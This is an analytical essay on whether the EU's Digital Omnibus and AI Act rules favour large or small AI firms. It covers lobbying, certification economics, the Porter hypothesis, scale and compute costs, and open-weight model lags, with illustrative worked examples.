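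Digiday, an advertising trade publication, shares the critics' expectation. Its article *The EU’s Digital Omnibus offers relief for ad tech* calls large platforms and AI companies the biggest winners, since they have the data and the compliance teams to act immediately. It also predicts that smaller advertising technology firms will gain from clearer rules. Both predictions are about the Commission's draft.

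### What data relief could do for start-ups

Requiring consent can itself favour the largest firms. A network with a billion accounts can show each user a consent request at the next login, while a start-up that wants to learn from public posts has no contact with the people who wrote them. Letting both proceed without consent removes part of the network's advantage. According to Digiday, British regulators have warned that overly narrow readings of data protection law can entrench large, integrated companies.

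Legal certainty may also be worth more to a small firm, because a large one can afford to launch a product and defend it in court. Martens (2025), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, supports the AI-training clause for a different reason. In *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, he argues that it would end the diverging interpretations by national data protection authorities, which he blames for delaying several advanced AI models in the EU by nearly a year. He adds that access to public social media posts would especially help small language communities, which have too little text to train on.

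IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), a letter from 13 business and consumer groups mostly in central and eastern Europe, makes the same case for smaller firms. It says start-ups face long, costly and uncertain legal assessments, and asks the Council to restore the clause it had removed at that stage. The letter gives no figures, and its signatories include general industry associations as well as AI groups.

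The Delors Centre doubts that the package would bring legal certainty. It cites the EU's data protection authorities, who thought the Commission's new definition of personal data would make the law harder to apply, and it expects large companies to exploit any loopholes first. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, likewise argues that unclear rules favour incumbents large enough to absorb the cost of uncertainty. The Council's decision to keep the old definition of personal data answers part of this objection. Martens and the Delors Centre both count legal uncertainty as a cost to business, but Martens expects the AI-training clause to reduce it, while the Delors Centre expects several of the amendments to add to it.

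The way a rule is drafted can matter as much as its general direction. The Commission proposed letting websites measure their own audiences without consent. The European AI Forum (EAIF, 2026) asked for the exemption to also cover outside contractors. A large platform can measure its audience with its own staff, but a small website usually pays someone to do it, so an exemption for in-house work alone would have favoured the platform. The Council's text covers contractors only if they use the data for nothing else.

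### When risk moves down the supply chain

Developers of general-purpose models know how they trained and tested them, but the firms that build on those models mostly do not. If the law stopped requiring developers to test and document their models, firms further down the supply chain might have to do that work instead.

Suppose a start-up with annual sales of €1 million builds a CV-sorting tool on a large developer's model. Before selling the tool, it has to check that the tool does not rank women below equally qualified men. If the developer shares its test results and the model's known failure modes, the start-up would only have to check what it has added, which would cost €20,000. Without that information, it would have to test the whole model from outside, for €80,000, and do so again after major updates. The difference is 6% of its annual sales. For 200 such start-ups, the extra cost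 would be €12 million, much of it spent repeating the same tests on the same model.

The effect on competition is worse if the developer also sells its own hiring tool, because it already has the information about its model that the start-up lacks. The submission hosted by AI Now warns that developers could also reserve their best model capabilities for their own applications. If a rejected applicant sues, the start-up may have to defend a decision it cannot fully explain, under a contract it had little power to negotiate with its supplier.

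The amounts in this example are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much testing moves downstream when a developer does less. However, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) provides a formal model in which an AI vendor decides how open to make its system to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to check the system, and a regulator can punish the vendor only if somebody has produced evidence. Customers who would find it expensive to switch vendors check less, because evidence of a problem is of little use to them. The vendor knows this, so it meets the minimum documentation requirement and spends less on prevention.

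The first and third rows below come from Burnat and Davidson's worked example. The other two rows come from solving their equations with the documentation requirement set to zero. With no prevention, the probability of harm would be 0.60.

| Cost of switching vendor | Documentation required | Customer's checking effort | Vendor's prevention effort | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
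| Low | No | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| High | Yes | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| High | No | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

In the model, dropping the requirement makes the customer check about 50% more, as the argument predicts, but the extra checking does not make up for what the vendor stops doing. Where switching vendors is expensive, most of what shifts to the customer is harm rather than work. The numbers are illustrative, and the model has only one vendor and one customer, so it cannot show whether small firms leave the market.

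So far, the Omnibus is a poor example of this mechanism, because it left developers' duties in place and strengthened suppliers' duty to hand over information. However, a start-up whose supplier's terms forbid high-risk uses must still find another model or do without the information. The argument would apply more strongly to a future law that relaxed developers' duties. Even then, some developers might keep supplying test results voluntarily to win customers, and a start-up that can easily change models would be well placed to ask for them.

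### Loosening the rules where foreign firms already lead

The Delors Centre also argues more generally that when a rule that held everyone back disappears, the firms that can expand fastest take most of the new business. In European digital markets, those are usually American companies that already have customers, cloud capacity and money. The European Digital SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology firms, expressed the same worry when it told the Commission to "avoid creating new advantages for foreign tech incumbents".

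The delayed models that Martens describes show how this could happen. For nearly a year, European developers faced less competition at home from those products. Faster approval would have removed that advantage, but it would also have given European users more choice and European application firms better models to build on. Because faster approval could reduce European developers' market share while increasing competition between models, the argument is stronger as one about European independence than about concentration.

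Linklaters objects to protecting European firms in this way. It compares the result to the Amish, American religious communities that avoid much modern technology, and warns that Europe could become a backwater. Without foreign competitors, the surviving European firms might also have little reason to improve.

There is little official evidence on either side. The Delors Centre notes that the Commission published estimates of the package's savings but did not weigh them against possible costs. Some of the savings were too small to change who leads a market. Dropping the database entry for systems that escape the high-risk label, an idea lawmakers later rejected, would have saved about €100 per company. The Council now wants the Commission to report on whether the data rules are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

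### Lobbying and who gets the rules rewritten

The critics' evidence on lobbying is more concrete. The technology industry's spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, according to figures in Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure*. The Delors Centre cites reports that by January 2026 Meta's representatives had met members of three right-wing groups in the European Parliament 38 times. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Inside Telecom that companies sought out the far right largely because it supported the Commission's deregulation plans.

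Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the industry's lobbying positions. According to the summary in The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of eight major changes closely match what large technology companies and their associations had asked for.

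These numbers show how much the firms lobbied, how much access they had and how closely the proposals matched their requests, but not whether the lobbying caused the proposals. The spending covers lobbying on all EU laws, and the comparison between the proposals and the firms' wish lists has no control group. Smaller firms' associations had also asked for a delay to the high-risk duties, and some wanted the AI-training clause, so a comparison with their wish lists might have found many matches too.

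The Council's reversal on some of the Commission's proposals is a more revealing case. In March 2026, Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official to ask about reports that the Council was withdrawing some of the proposals. Duffy (2026) published the email in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*. About seven months after it was sent, under an Irish presidency, the Council restored many of the withdrawn proposals. Duffy, writing with Vranken for LobbyControl, attributes the reversal to a lobbying campaign that Ireland and Germany supported. The email proves that Meta was worried and had access to officials, but not that it changed a vote. Germany backed weaker data rules for AI, according to Duffy, but voted against the final position along with Austria and Estonia. It objected, among other things, to weak protection for trade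 secrets.

Ireland, where most of the big American AI companies have their European headquarters, has its own interest in light regulation. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe how companies can share the gains from light regulation with their host country through well-paid jobs and exports, while other countries bear some of the downsides. They use Ireland's history of low taxes and light regulation as an example. Their theory of incentives makes the critics' account of the reversal plausible, but it is not evidence about the October decision.

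Stigler's idea that industries obtain the rules they want needs some adjustment here, because his incumbents sought rules that kept rivals out, whereas these companies want rules removed. Removing them harms rivals only if the rules had held the large firms back considerably more than their rivals. Lobbying shows that a company expects to gain from a change. In the two-firm example above, the large firm gains in both versions, so it would lobby for the relief whether or not its rival suffered.

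Some changes that industry groups wanted may even protect smaller companies. The Commission proposed that browsers automatically send each user's privacy choices to websites. The Council deleted this proposal, and the 13 groups behind the September letter welcomed the change. Digiday had expected publishers to lose power if browser and operating-system settings became the main way to control privacy, and Google and Apple make the most widely used browsers.

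The positions of smaller rivals are therefore better evidence of how lighter rules would affect competition than those of the largest firms. In the two-firm example, the small firm would support the relief if both firms saved the same amount and oppose it if the large firm saved four times as much. Europe's smaller technology firms are divided. The Digital SME Alliance warned of new advantages for foreign incumbents, while the groups behind the September letter, speaking partly for start-ups, wanted the AI-training clause restored.

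## The case that strong rules make firms compete on quality

Both previous arguments treat regulation as a burden and differ over who carries most of it. A third group of writers argues that good rules also change what firms compete on. If every seller must show that its product is safe, a careless firm can no longer win customers by skipping the tests, and people who trust the products buy more of them.

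Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, claim that the AI Act can give companies legal certainty, consumer trust and "ethical competitiveness". They point to aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years as safety rules became stricter. Better engines and navigation probably account for part of that drop. Strict safety rules can also coexist with high concentration, since Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. Gervais Ducouret and Iranfar (2025), who works for the certification company CertX, likewise say in *From regulation to innovation* that the AI Act turns compliance into a competitive advantage.

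The case combines three independent arguments: that buyers cannot judge quality without help, that regulation pushes firms to innovate, and that one European rule is better than 27 national ones.

### Hidden quality

Suppose half the CV-sorting tools on sale are safe and half are unsafe. A safe tool is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply. An unsafe one is worth 40 and is cheap to make. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 70. Sellers of safe tools would lose at least 10 on each sale, so they leave the market and the price falls to 40. Buyers would pay more than 80 for a tool they knew was safe, but nobody sells one. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars as his example.

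Certification can bring the safe sellers back and so improve the quality of what is on sale, but it can also exclude small firms whose tools are just as safe. Suppose a safe tool costs 80 to make and is worth 100 to buyers, and a certificate costs 30,000 however many tools the firm sells. For a firm that sells 3,000 tools, the certificate adds 10 to the cost of each, so the firm can sell them at 90 and find buyers. For a firm that sells 1,000, the certificate adds 30, which brings the cost of each tool to 110, more than any buyer would pay.

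In this example the small firm had already left, because it could not cover its costs at 70 either. Certification does more damage where the market worked fairly well without it. Suppose that of every 100 tools, 60 come from large safe firms, 15 from small safe firms and 25 from unsafe ones. Without certification, buyers pay up to 85 and every safe firm makes a profit. If the large firms then get certificates, the remaining tools are worth only 62.5 on average, and the small safe firms have to leave. With these values, safe firms can survive in a market without certification as long as they supply at least two thirds of it. Nobody seems to have measured that share for high-risk AI.

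The certificate must also be hard to fake. Since providers often do their own conformity assessment, an unsafe seller could spend 10 on the paperwork, falsely declare its tool safe and charge 90 instead of 40, a net gain of 40 per tool. Only an expected penalty above 40 per tool would deter it, so the argument depends heavily on enforcement.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people behave in a market where some AI systems are bad. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each of ten rounds they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. With no information about the systems, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. The overuse fits poorly with Akerlof's account, in which buyers become more cautious as quality falls.

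In this experiment, showing people each system's accuracy helped them avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones. However, it did not make them use AI more often. Even participants who had full information about the systems delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Disclosure therefore moved demand towards better products without increasing it, which supports the claim that rules make firms compete on quality, but not the claim that they enlarge the market.

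### What firms would do without a rule

If accuracy scores help buyers this much, good firms have a reason to publish them voluntarily. In theory the best firm publishes first, then the second best, and so on, until buyers assume that any firm that hasn't published has a poor score.

Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025), a policy brief by the economist Mario Mariniello, gives the sceptics' reply along these lines. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. But developers already compete hard on accuracy, so Mariniello expects the market to reward it and doubts that the law needs to require it. A firm that would have tested its product anyway must now also document the tests in the prescribed form, which adds cost without improving the product. A large employer can also judge the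 quality of several tools before buying by trying them on old job applications.

Voluntary disclosure often falls short, though. Erlei and colleagues review earlier research in which sellers published their flattering results and withheld the rest. Public hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices. Public report cards also changed how health care providers behaved, but led some to select patients by risk.

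The sceptics' reply is also much weaker for harms that fall on someone other than the buyer. An employer will eventually notice if a tool recommends poor workers, but has less reason to notice if it turns away good applicants because they are women. The applicants did not choose the tool. Mariniello cites a study in which removing gender bias from prediction models in online retail raised financial costs by 8% to 10%. A firm that did this voluntarily could lose business to one that did not, and a rule that applies to both removes that disadvantage. Such a rule protects applicants, but there is no obvious reason why employers would buy more tools as a result.

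### Whether buyers pay for certified AI

There is little evidence that buyers pay more for certified AI. Most research from 2025 and 2026 records what people say they would do or what they do in an experiment, rather than actual sales.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. Seeing a labelled system also made them trust unlabelled ones less. The small safe firm in the example above would therefore lose customers because its larger rivals have certificates. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, and none of the three measured what people would pay. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) found that people give products without a data-security label an intermediate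 level of trust, much as Akerlof's buyers offer an average price.

The best evidence on whether people will pay for privacy comes from Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*. They offered 610 people a shopping assistant that saved money but might leak their data to a seller, who would then offer them worse terms. When participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, the threat to privacy did not put them off. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, fewer used the assistant than in a comparison group facing the same financial risk without a leak. Participants could then bid real money for a label that revealed whether a future system was safe, and on average they bid more than its financial value to them. However, the label was always accurate, unlike many real privacy labels.

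Trust may also affect how many customers a firm gets more than how much it can charge. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026), a survey, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an AI agent, but among those willing to pay, trust did not predict how much they would pay. Usercentrics (2026), which sells privacy technology and so has an obvious interest in the result, reports that 52% of consumers in seven countries would pay extra, 7% on average, for brands that are open about their use of AI. People also often say they would pay for privacy and then do not.

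Labels are also a limited guide to quality. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023) found that labels ease worries about data more than worries about performance, although they matter more in high-stakes uses. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, accepts that a certificate is commercially weak unless buyers, investors and regulators act on it.

Business customers already consider compliance when choosing suppliers. *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation* (Martin, Matt and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with nine German start-ups and ten lawyers, investors and other advisers, held around the time the GDPR took effect. Before the GDPR, authorities rarely enforced data protection law, and most customers did not ask about it. Eight months after it took effect, founders said that business customers would not deal with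 suppliers that could not credibly claim to comply, and several had dropped partners over doubts about their compliance. Consumers still chose mainly by function and price. One lawyer described a social network that had advertised itself as privacy-friendly and found that users did not care.

Nine start-ups are too few to show how common this is, but the contrast between businesses and consumers is plausible. Most high-risk AI goes to employers, banks and hospitals, so demand for compliant AI could become strong once the high-risk duties apply. But these customers seem to want compliance mainly because authorities began enforcing the law. They treat it as a condition of doing business, and nothing in the interviews suggests they pay extra for it.

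### When privacy rules raise demand

Economists can specify when the trust argument should hold. Lefouili, Madio and Toh (2024), in *Privacy Regulation and Quality‐Enhancing Innovation*, model a platform that offers a free service and earns money by passing users' data to other companies. When the law limits how many companies may receive the data, the platform earns less from each photo or post, so it has less reason to develop features that encourage posting. But people who had stayed away over privacy fears now join, so each new feature gets more people to share, which gives the platform more reason to develop such features.

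The second effect wins if enough users care about privacy. In the model, some users do not mind at all how many companies see their data, and the rest mind to different degrees. A limit on disclosure increases innovation if the share of users who mind is greater than

1 − θ₁/θ₂,

where θ₁ is how much the least sensitive of them minds and θ₂ how much the most sensitive does. If the most sensitive user minds twice as much as the least sensitive, more than half of all users must care. If the difference is tenfold, it must be more than 90%. Where opinions vary that widely, few people are on the verge of joining, and a limit on disclosure attracts fewer newcomers.

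Even when the share is too low for that, users may gain more in privacy from the limit than they lose in new features. But the model has only one firm, so it cannot show whether privacy rules bring in competitors. Lefouili and colleagues also assume that users can see how much data the platform discloses, whereas buyers in Akerlof's market cannot see quality before they buy.

The GDPR is the law most likely to have produced this kind of demand. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review, Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical paper on whether the GDPR had increased trust, and it concluded that the law had not. They add that people routinely use technology from companies they say they distrust.

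### The Porter hypothesis

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that environmental regulation can help the firms it restricts. In the weak version of his hypothesis, rules lead firms to innovate in ways they otherwise would not. In the strong version, those innovations are worth more than the cost of complying, so firms become more competitive than they would have been without the rules. An obvious objection to the strong version is that firms don't need a law to make them do something profitable. Porter's supporters answer that firms overlook opportunities, or put off a costly reorganisation until someone forces them to act.

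The weak version of the argument, that strong rules encourage innovation, has decent support. Martin and colleagues report that reviews of environmental rules mostly find positive effects on innovation, though there are exceptions. Stricter pesticide rules led companies to develop fewer but less toxic products.

*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) found a similar shift in the direction of innovation among German firms. Up to 2020, the GDPR did not reduce innovation overall. But according to Martin and von Grafenstein's summary of the results, sales of products new to the firm but not to the market rose by 1.8%, while sales of truly novel products fell by 0.9%. Smaller and younger firms helped drive the change. This matters for competition because a new firm usually needs something novel to win customers from an established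 one.

There is much less evidence for the strong version. A study of 11 large American financial companies found that those with more business in Europe later invested more in AI and earned more from it, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to put their data in order. But these are among the richest companies in the world, and the GDPR covers only their European operations. In a 2019 survey of German businesses, 35% said the GDPR had made innovation harder, and fewer than 5% said it had made innovation easier. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of the "new" products in the German data were old ones that firms had altered to comply with the GDPR, without adding any benefit that customers would pay for. They conclude that the GDPR's overall effect on innovation in Europe has been negative.

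### Redirecting innovation

Even if rules do not increase innovation, they can steer it towards products that European firms might be better placed to sell. Mariniello hopes for this and cites the 2019 interviews as evidence that the GDPR steered start-ups towards privacy-preserving software, but the interviews support a narrower claim. None of the nine start-ups had made significant innovations of its own to comply, and six had bought tools or services from others. Two were developing products to help other firms manage identities and consent. Four had dropped products or features because of data protection, and one of them had given up about a fifth of the ideas it had seriously pursued.

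Two of the start-ups interviewed also refused to use digital services from outside the EU for important functions, and others preferred to avoid them because that made compliance easier. This preference for European suppliers helps European companies win business from the large American cloud companies, whether or not their products are better.

The GDPR created a market for privacy technology, but European firms do not lead it. An industry directory listed 51 suppliers in 2017 and 192 in 2018, nearly half of them based in Europe. In 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein described American firms as dominant and European ones as marginal. American companies also needed the tools, and European suppliers found it harder to grow in a fragmented market with less venture capital.

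European companies' AI research has shifted only slightly toward methods that need little data. A study that runs to 2021 found that they increased their patents for these methods by 1.6% and reduced their patents for methods that need a lot of data by 1.5%. American companies kept a wide lead in both kinds of patent.

### One rule instead of 27

Without the AI Act, each member state could write its own AI law. Suppose complying with each national law would cost a firm €50,000, and complying with the EU law costs €200,000 once. A firm that sells in ten countries saves €300,000 under the common rule. One that sells only at home pays €150,000 more. Common rules therefore favour firms that want to expand, including start-ups, over those that stay local.

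A larger market can also support more competitors. In the free-entry model used earlier, a single country with a compliance cost of 300 can support four firms, whereas four of these countries combined into one market can support nine. Customers in each country then have more than twice as many suppliers to choose from, even though the four countries may have fewer firms in total.

This works only if the common rule means the same thing everywhere, and countries have often interpreted the GDPR differently. Mariniello blames this fragmentation, more than regulation itself, for Europe's shortage of large digital companies. Researchers at a German university hospital shared very little patient data because of complex compliance requirements, while the Dutch and Austrian interpretations seem more permissive. In Finland, research on medical registries continued as before under the GDPR and declined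 only after the country introduced its own law on the reuse of health data, according to a study that Martin and von Grafenstein cite. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, also considers fragmented markets a bigger obstacle than the rules, though she accepts that Europe's reputation for strictness deters people from founding companies.

The single-market argument is a reason not to abolish the AI Act, but it is a weak objection to the Omnibus, which keeps one law for all 27 countries. Uneven enforcement is a more serious threat, and the Omnibus addresses it mainly for large companies. Google will answer only to the AI Office for most of the systems it builds on its own models, while a start-up that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model will still depend on how national authorities interpret the law.

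## The case that scale, networks and capital matter more than regulation

Some writers doubt that lighter rules would greatly change which firms survive in European AI markets, although both supporters and critics of the Omnibus expect some change. These writers think that a few firms lead in AI because models are expensive to train, advanced chips are scarce and most of the capital is outside Europe, and that simpler paperwork would change none of these conditions.

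### Europe had no Google before the GDPR either

The gap between American and European technology companies is older than most of Europe's digital rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, relies on this fact in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). Europe produced no company comparable to Google or Facebook, although its rules were looser in their early years. When the two companies started, in 1998 and 2004, EU data protection law was weaker than the GDPR. A directive from 2000 also shielded online platforms from any general duty to monitor what users posted, much as American law did, and the Commission opened its first antitrust investigation into Google only in 2010.

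Bradford attributes Europe's lag in technology to four weaknesses other than regulation: a digital market still split along national lines, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failed founders, and immigration policies that attract too little foreign talent. She does not measure how much each contributes. American politicians often blame regulation instead. In early 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit that heavy regulation had left the EU "late to the race", according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

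Mariniello agrees with Bradford. In Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), he notes that Europe's share of the world's high-tech research spending fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% ten years later, well before the GDPR applied, as European industry concentrated on products such as cars. He also notes that Chinese developers may train chatbots only on government-approved information and face frequent new decrees, yet one estimate put their best models just two months behind American ones. He suggests that energy and finance may matter more than regulation. In the EU, industrial electricity cost more than twice as much as in China in 2024, and private AI investment was far lower than in China or the United States.

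These comparisons are good evidence that light rules are not enough to produce technology giants and that strict rules do not always prevent them, but weaker evidence that rules have little effect. China keeps out many American services, so its developers had a protected home market as well as strict rules. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar whose work Bradford disputes, wrote in a review for Jotwell that several of her arguments can be countered. He expects EU limits on data use to affect AI development significantly.

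Bradford and Mariniello also mostly explain why few leading companies are European, not how concentrated European markets are. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a third of the European chatbot market, its HHI would be 3,333. The market would be more concentrated if Mistral had 80% of it, with an HHI of at least 6,400.

### Creating value and redistributing it

Mariniello also separates two effects that people often confuse when they argue about deregulation. A rule has an efficiency effect if it changes the total value the economy creates, and a distributive effect if it changes who gets that value. He counts two kinds of value, productivity and "digital fairness", which covers privacy, safety, security and similar goods. A change that raises the sum of the two is an efficiency gain, but it also has a distributive effect if either one falls, because some people care more about the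 one that fell.

Suppose a duplicate form costs firms €5 million a year and protects nobody. Abolishing it creates €5 million of value. Now suppose a limit on the use of health data costs firms €5 million a year in lost profits but spares patients €5 million worth of harm. Abolishing the limit moves €5 million from patients to firms and creates no value overall. Firms gain the same amount in both cases, so a calculation of their gains alone doesn't show the difference.

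Mariniello looked at the impact assessments for 14 major EU digital initiatives since 2019 and found that none mentioned a possible negative effect on growth. The Commission therefore seems to overlook such trade-offs both when it adds rules and when it removes them.

He further divides distributive effects into "mitigating" and "steering" ones. When the Digital Markets Act stops a platform from ranking its own services first, value moves from the platform to its rivals, but business models change little. The GDPR, by contrast, steers firms towards products that use less data.

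Mariniello claims that regulation explains little of Europe's overall lag, but a rule that barely affects that lag can still determine which firms survive. He concedes in the Bruegel commentary that rules can favour concentration by burdening small companies disproportionately.

### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

A developer pays to train a model once and can then serve millions of people at little extra cost each, as Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) notes in *AI and the Economy*. Suppose two developers each spend €1 billion a year on training, and serving one customer for a year costs €50 in computing power. The larger developer has 100 million customers and an average cost of €60 per customer, while the smaller one has 10 million customers and an average cost of €150. If both charge €70 a year, the larger developer makes an annual profit of €1 billion, and the smaller one loses €80 per customer.

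Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. If training were the only cost that mattered, the market for general-purpose models would be a natural monopoly, because two developers would each pay to train a model when one model would be enough. But a second firm enters if it can cover its own costs, even if that raises the industry's total cost.

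In the model of entry used earlier, each of two competing firms earns (a − c)²/9b before fixed costs, while a monopolist earns (a − c)²/4b. The market therefore has room for only one firm if the fixed cost is more than four ninths of a monopolist's earnings before fixed costs. Real developers sell somewhat different products, which leaves room for more of them.

In the earlier example with large fixed costs (a − c = 1,000, b = 1 and F = 10,000), a compliance cost barely changed the number of firms. Changes in the fixed cost or the number of customers change that number much more, as the table shows. Having four times as many customers divides b by four, because each extra unit then lowers the price less.

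| Change in the market for models | Number of firms it can support |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Compliance cost of 300 | 8.9 |
| Fixed cost doubles | 6.1 |
| Fixed cost quadruples | 4 |
| Four times as many customers | 19 |
| Four times as many customers, and fixed cost quadruples | 9 |

The compliance cost would have to reach about 2,350 to reduce the number of firms from nine to eight. The market for CV-sorting tools is more like the smaller example, where a − c and F are both 100 and a compliance cost of 23 would have the same effect.

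### Why a growing market can stay concentrated

If the number of customers quadrupled and nothing else changed, the market would have room for 19 developers. The economist John Sutton explained in 1991 why this often doesn't happen. He compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large national markets could support many firms when all of them sold much the same thing, such as salt or sugar, but even the largest markets stayed concentrated when firms competed through advertising, as in soft drinks and breakfast cereals.

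A larger market made it worthwhile to spend more on advertising, and firms that could not match the leaders' budgets fell behind. Economists call such fixed costs endogenous because the competing firms choose how much to spend. The cost of building a salt works, by contrast, depends mainly on technology.

Training budgets seem to work like those advertising budgets. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If customers and fixed costs both quadruple, the market in the table still has room for only nine firms.

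In a standard version of Sutton's model, each firm chooses how good to make its product, and a 1% improvement raises its fixed cost by γ%. Firms enter until the next one would make a loss. The number of firms N then satisfies

N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2.

The market has room for 3.7 firms if γ is 4 and 5.8 if γ is 8. The equation does not include the size of the market. It also leaves out the price of chips, because firms train bigger models when chips are cheaper. With γ at 4, a compliance cost equal to 3% of each firm's total fixed spending lowers the number of firms only from 3.73 to 3.67, and that share of spending shrinks as training budgets grow.

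Nobody seems to have measured γ for AI models. The theory also requires enough customers to switch to the best model. If most choose a slightly weaker model at a much lower price, a developer cannot win the market by outspending its rivals.

### Chips and cloud capacity

Few companies can supply the computing power that developers need. Meyers and Bourreau (2025) found in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* that a small number of firms have a very strong position in renting out AI chips, and that one firm appears to dominate chip design. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the report.

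Changing cloud provider can also be difficult. Software may not run well on another provider's system, and some providers charge customers "egress fees" to move their data out, a practice the EU's Data Act bans. But challengers in chips and cloud computing are attracting heavy investment, and Meyers and Bourreau want authorities to give these challengers time.

Computing power may also be getting scarcer. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage favours companies that already have chips and makes entry harder for newcomers. But it can also protect the leading developer's existing rivals. If the leader can serve only 60 of every 100 customers, the other 40 must go elsewhere, however good its model is.

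### Data feedback

A popular model produces more data about what users want, which its developer can use to improve the model and attract more users. Whether this loop ends in monopoly depends on how strong it is. Suppose 1% more users improve a model by x%, and a 1% better model attracts y% more users. A developer that starts with 10% more users than its rival then gains another 10xy% in the first round, 10(xy)²% in the second, and so on.

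If xy is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last, and the lead settles at 10/(1 − xy)%. If x is 0.1 and y is 3, it settles at about 14%. If x rises to 0.4 and y is still 3, xy is 1.2 and the lead keeps growing. Zeytoon-Nejad expects learning from use to strengthen the leading firms but doesn't estimate x or y.

Rivals can also learn from the leader, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an April 2026 analysis of whether Chinese and open-model companies could use distillation to keep up with the most advanced models.

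### Network effects and switching

Network effects created many of the older digital monopolies. They are direct when users benefit from each other's presence, as on a messaging app. They are indirect when a large number of users attracts other companies, which then attract more users, as when developers write apps for a popular operating system.

Chatbots have weak direct network effects, because the answers a person gets do not improve when a friend signs up. Indirect effects could become stronger as AI systems start to act for people. An assistant that can book a train needs a connection to the railway company, and the company might build connections for only the two or three most popular assistants.

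Meyers and Bourreau see no compelling reason to expect the "winner takes all" outcomes of some other digital markets in AI. They do worry about switching costs, because an assistant that has learned someone's habits over two years is hard to leave. They suggest that the industry find a way for users to take their history to a competing service.

Companies can keep switching costs low by using several suppliers at once. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) searched public sources for the AI tools that American start-ups use internally. One start-up, Sawmills, used Anthropic's Claude, models based on OpenAI's GPT, and GitHub Copilot to plan, write and debug its software. Across all the start-ups, OpenAI's products made up 49% of mentions, Anthropic's 22%, GitHub Copilot 12%, the coding tool Cursor 11% and Google's products 6%. If these were market shares, the HHI would be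 about 3,190, but they are only a rough guide because mentions are not sales, and Copilot and Cursor run partly on other companies' models.

### The market for models in late 2026

Only a few developers are at the frontier, and none of them is European. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's best model scored 159 in late May 2026, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. Three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, followed with 150 to 152.

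However, the leaders do not seem secure. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the highest score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice. The margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but such close competition does not suggest the market is turning into a monopoly.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further pressure on the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the most advanced closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the test, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one for hacking and related skills.

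*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to public tests. The shorter estimates may therefore understate how far behind open models are.

It is not clear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the length of task that open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones.

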